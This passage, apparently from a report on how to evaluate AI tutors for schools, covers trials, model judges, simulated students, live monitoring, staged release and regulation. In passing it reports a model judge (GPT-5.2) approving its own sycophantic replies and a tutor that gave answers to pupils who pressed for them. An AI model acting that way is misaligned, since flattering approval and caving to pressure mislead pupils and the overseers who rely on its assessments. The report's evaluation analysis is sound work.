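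Finally, the result applies only to similar pupils using the tutor in similar ways. Even three million messages without a failure in teenagers' maths lessons would be little evidence of how the tutor performs for a nine-year-old doing history homework alone at night.

### Tests, pilots and trials

Benchmarks such as *SAFETUTORS* and *SHAPE* can compare tutors on the same items and show whether a known fault has been fixed. Their failure rates don't predict how often a tutor will fail in a classroom, because researchers chose many of the items to provoke failures. In red-team tests, people try to make a tutor misbehave, and one success proves that a fault exists. But a hundred failed attempts don't show how often the tutor would fail with children, because attackers' messages are not a sample of what children type.

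A pilot shows what real pupils do with a tutor and which faults are common. To show that pupils learn more, a supplier needs a randomised trial with a test taken without the tutor. A standard approximation for the size of each group is

pupils per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For 0.10 SD, the typical effect in education trials, each group needs about 1,600 pupils. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces the number, while assigning whole classes increases it. If each of the 1,600 pupils with the tutor sent 1,000 messages in a year, the trial would produce 1.6 million messages, still too few to rule out one harmful message in a million. A trial that settles whether a tutor teaches well can thus leave its rarest harms unmeasured.

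Few studies of AI tutors measure learning. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured what people learned, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 were not designed to measure learning, so its absence is not a flaw in them. But a supplier who cites "research on AI tutors" is probably citing studies that evaluated the tutor's replies rather than their effect on learning.

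### How far to trust a model judge

Because people read slowly, most large tests use model judges. Researchers often check them against people with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each pass 90% of replies would agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they agree 91% of the time, their kappa is only 0.5.

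On this measure, the best judges agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other. *ELBench* (2026), a test of language models for education, reports a kappa of 0.83 between its judge and human graders, compared with 0.86 between the humans themselves. The researchers chose that judge from five candidates because it agreed best with people, which may inflate the figure slightly.

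Human graders don't always agree, though. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), an audit of a programming tutor, teaching assistants showed low agreement on overall quality (kappa 0.32), partly because nearly every reply scored close to the maximum on several measures. The judge and the assistants ranked the options in much the same order but differed in how generously they scored them. A judge can therefore help decide which of two tutors is better, but a figure such as "90% of replies were good" depends heavily on who graded them.

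Agreement between a model and human graders also depends on which quality they are grading. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's scores with those of experienced maths tutors. The rankings correlated at 0.79 for how caring a reply was but only 0.54 for how useful it was, where a school would want the closer agreement.

The definition of success can matter more than the choice of judge. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) had five small open models tutor a simulated student in 2,250 conversations, each followed by a new problem. The student succeeded 42.1% of the time when the answer had to match the correct one exactly. The success rate for the same conversations was 81.3% when a model judge could also give credit for sound reasoning and differently worded answers. For example, a student who responded to 3x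 + 5 = 20 with "take off the 5, then share by 3" would fail the exact-match test but might get credit from the judge.

Four judges from three companies gave similar results in this study, and their kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.74 to 0.91. This shows that they applied the generous rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. The scores also barely changed when the researchers gave the tutors a false diagnosis of the student's misconception, so a success rate of 81% was no evidence that the tutors were adapting to the student. Suppliers should publish results under both a strict and a generous rule.

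A model that judges a tutor's replies can share the tutor's faults and so miss them, as GPT-5.2 did when it approved its own sycophantic replies. Using a judge model from another company reduces this risk, but people should still check a random sample of the replies it passed.

### Whether simulated students behave like pupils

Simulated students let a developer run thousands of conversations, including some that nobody should try on a child, such as those with a deliberately false diagnosis. But they imitate real pupils poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the pupil's next message in real maths chats from Eedi. When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Small models trained on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time.

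The prompted models also gave too many correct answers and wrote too formally. One model wrote a polite, punctuated sentence where a real pupil had typed "yes". A simulated pupil who is right too often makes any tutor look good. The simple prompt came almost unchanged from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, so the gains they reported for their tutor are weaker evidence than they appear. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough comparisons with real students before wide deployment.

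Training a simulator on one learner's records helps it predict what that learner will do. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators of 60 individual learners of chess, English writing or maths. The chess simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The paper also tests how simulators respond to teaching, but its score counts how often the simulator reaches the corrected answer after guidance, whether or not the real learner would have. A simulator that always followed guidance would therefore get full marks, even though real pupils often ignore help, as many did with Khanmigo.

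Simulated students are useful for finding faults and comparing versions before release, but they cannot show how much children will learn. A tutor may score well with both a simulated student and a model judge only because the two language models are biased toward the same kind of tutor.

### What live monitoring catches

Only monitoring after release can collect enough messages to find very rare harms. Millions of teachers use AI tools from MagicSchool, which runs 21 model judges on samples of its products' output. Each judge looks for one fault, such as giving away too much of an answer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes MagicSchool staff, describes how false alarms overwhelmed the system. In six months the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags.

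The team narrowed the definitions to clear, serious failures and chose a suitable model for each judge. For most faults, it also ran the same judge up to five times and raised an alert only if every run found the reply at fault. On 2,482 artificial test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed faults among them rose from 24 to 43, so analysts could expect about half of the flags to be real.

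Requiring unanimity can hide real failures. If one run catches a failure 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all five will catch it only 59% of the time. Runs of the same model usually agree, so the true loss is probably smaller. To check, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the judges caught them all. But some judges were tested on only 12 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true rate as low as 73.5%. The cases were also deliberately obvious. Many judges see one reply without the rest of the conversation, so they cannot detect a tutor that gradually starts explaining every step.

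### When the model changes

An upgrade to one of MagicSchool's judge models cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate before they could be sure that the products had not become worse.

Changes to the tutor's own model matter more. The Eedi trial used a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in a footnote the researchers advise anyone building something similar to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial's finding of no harmful messages therefore applies to a model they no longer recommend. The newer model is probably better at maths, but in the *SHAPE* test it nearly always gave the answer to students who pressed for it.

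By the end of a trial that lasts a school year, the model tested is usually outdated, and schools can't repeat the trial after every update. But a supplier can replay saved conversations through both the old and new versions. If each version fails 20 out of 1,000, the score is unchanged, but 15 of the new version's failures may be in conversations that the old one handled well, and somebody should read those 15. The supplier should also avoid changing the tutor and the judge that scores it at the same time, and it needs a contract that lets it keep the old model until the checks are finished.

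Safety tests need repeating after any change of model, and a change to the prompt can matter as much. Evidence about learning probably stays valid longer when it concerns the tutor's design, such as a rule that pupils must attempt a problem first. Even then, a supplier should use a short test to confirm that pupils still do as well without the tutor.

### A staged release

Since no single test is enough, it makes sense to let more pupils use a tutor as the evidence grows. The stages below illustrate this with invented numbers of pupils.

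| Stage | Users | What it can show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Staff and simulated pupils | Known faults, behaviour under pressure | A serious failure that staff can reproduce |
| Full review | 100 pupils, with a person approving each message | How often a teacher must step in | A draft that would have endangered a pupil |
| Classroom pilot | 1,000 pupils, with a teacher present | Common errors, false alarms, actual use | A missed report of abuse, or errors above an agreed limit |
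| Randomised trial | At least 3,200 pupils, half with the tutor | Learning without the tutor, including weeks later | Test scores clearly below the comparison group's |
| Wider release | Several times more pupils at each step | Rare harms | More harmful messages than expected |

The upper limit a pilot can set on the rate of harmful messages depends on how many messages people check, not how many pupils send. If 1,000 pupils each exchange 100 messages a week with the tutor for six weeks, the pilot produces 600,000 messages. If people read a random 6,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the limit is one in 2,000. Software can screen the rest, but that helps only if the supplier knows how many harmful messages the software misses.

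Stopping rules also have to change as a service grows. In a small pilot, one dangerous message is a good reason to stop. At a million messages a day, even a tutor that makes only one message in a million harmful will send about one harmful message a day, so the same rule would keep it shut almost permanently. At that rate, five or more harmful messages in a day would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so five could trigger suspending the tutor or going back to the previous version. Staff would still have to respond to each case at once for the sake of the child involved. Whether one harmful message a day is acceptable is a political question, and none of the official rules and proposals below gives a figure.

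### What England, the EU and US proposals require

| Source | Status | Covers a tutor that only converses? | Proof of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Guidance | Yes | Evidence for any claims, but no required trial |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applying from December 2027 | Probably not, unless it assesses pupils | None |
| ExcelinEd's model policy | Text for US states to adopt | Yes | Section left blank |
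| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Proposal for US states | Usually not as high-risk | Evidence of benefit at renewal |

England's standards, which the Department for Education updated in January 2026, cover products including "personal tutors and chatbots". Suppliers should test with a realistic range of users, including children, and test each new version or model before release. They should also assess the risks, run a complaints process and publish their safety policies. A company that rents its model from another firm is still responsible for making sure the model meets the standards.

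The section on cognitive development is unusually specific about teaching. A tutor should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Suppliers should publish a child-development plan with outcome measures and review dates, which could provide evidence of learning if schools insisted on seeing the results. But the standards set no minimum effect, and they call for "sufficient" testing without defining "sufficient". According to Stone King, the update did not substantively change the requirements on complying with existing law, so a school can probably best enforce the new sections through its contract.

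The EU AI Act is binding, but its high-risk category covers only particular uses in education. These include deciding admissions, detecting cheating in tests, and evaluating learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to steer a pupil's learning. A tutor that estimates a pupil's skill and uses the estimate to pick the next problem is probably high-risk, while a chatbot that only answers questions and gives hints probably is not. The Act could therefore place heavier duties on tutors that adapt to each pupil than on those that don't.

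Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy, but need not show that pupils learn. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by then can qualify for a grace period unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers will want to know whether a new underlying model counts as such a change.

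*Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model law from the US education policy group ExcelinEd, covers generative AI that teaches students directly. It would require suppliers to complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it every year, measure errors and bias, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its "Educational Efficacy" section is "intentionally left blank", so a state that adopted the text unchanged would still not know whether a supplier's tutor teaches students anything.

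The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states reserve the strictest checks for AI that affects matters such as discipline, placement and grades. It regards tutoring that supports pupils' reasoning as a potential benefit. But its high-risk examples include systems that monitor pupils' mental health, so a tutor that watches for distress, as England expects tutors to do, might count as high-risk. Approval would lapse after three years unless the school system documented, among other things, an educational benefit. That is a long time to wait for evidence, since the model behind a tutor may change several times in that period.

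The same proposal would have buyers record who tested a product and whether the tester profits from its sale. This offers a way to resolve the dispute in New York over company-funded research. The supplier could pay for the trial while an independent group chooses the test, holds the data and publishes the result, whatever it is. States are better placed than districts to arrange this, since thousands of districts would otherwise have to check the same product separately.

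### Who pays when a tutor does harm

Liability could make up for weak testing if suppliers expect to pay for the harm they cause. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Makers can therefore owe compensation for a defect even if they were not careless. In the US, families such as the Raines have to take companies to court. The Federation of American Scientists wants school contracts to make suppliers liable for data breaches caused by negligence.

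Liability works best when harm is severe and leaves a record, as when a tutor gives a child dangerous instructions, but it does much less about poor teaching. If a tutor leaves a class 0.05 SD behind, no parent will notice and no court could trace one pupil's lower grade to the tutor, so that harm has to be detected in an educational trial. Deleting chats quickly protects privacy but can remove evidence a family would need, so a supplier should preserve the relevant messages once somebody reports a serious incident. Contracts should settle in advance whether the tutoring company or the model provider pays when an update causes harm.

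### Whether heavy proof favours large firms

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments only postponed the problem. Expensive proof could leave the tutor market to a few large companies. If a trial costs $1 million (an invented figure), a supplier with a million pupils pays $1 per pupil, while one with 10,000 pupils pays $100, several times the yearly cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo. Large firms can also collect three million messages in days.

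Much of this burden could shrink if the required proof grew with the number of pupils, as in the staged release. A supplier with 500 pupils would need safety tests and close supervision but not yet a large trial. Small suppliers could also share trials. Testing four tutors separately, with 1,600 pupils per group, would require 12,800 pupils, but sharing one comparison group would reduce that to 8,000. The Federation of American Scientists proposes workshops and standard forms for small suppliers. The EU's amendments simplify some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

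Basic child-safety requirements should not shrink for small companies in the same way, because dangerous advice from a small company is just as dangerous. Some small firms will find even these requirements too expensive. But weak requirements don't necessarily help small firms. A school with no evidence to compare will probably buy from a company it has heard of. A good independent trial would give an unknown supplier evidence to show the school.
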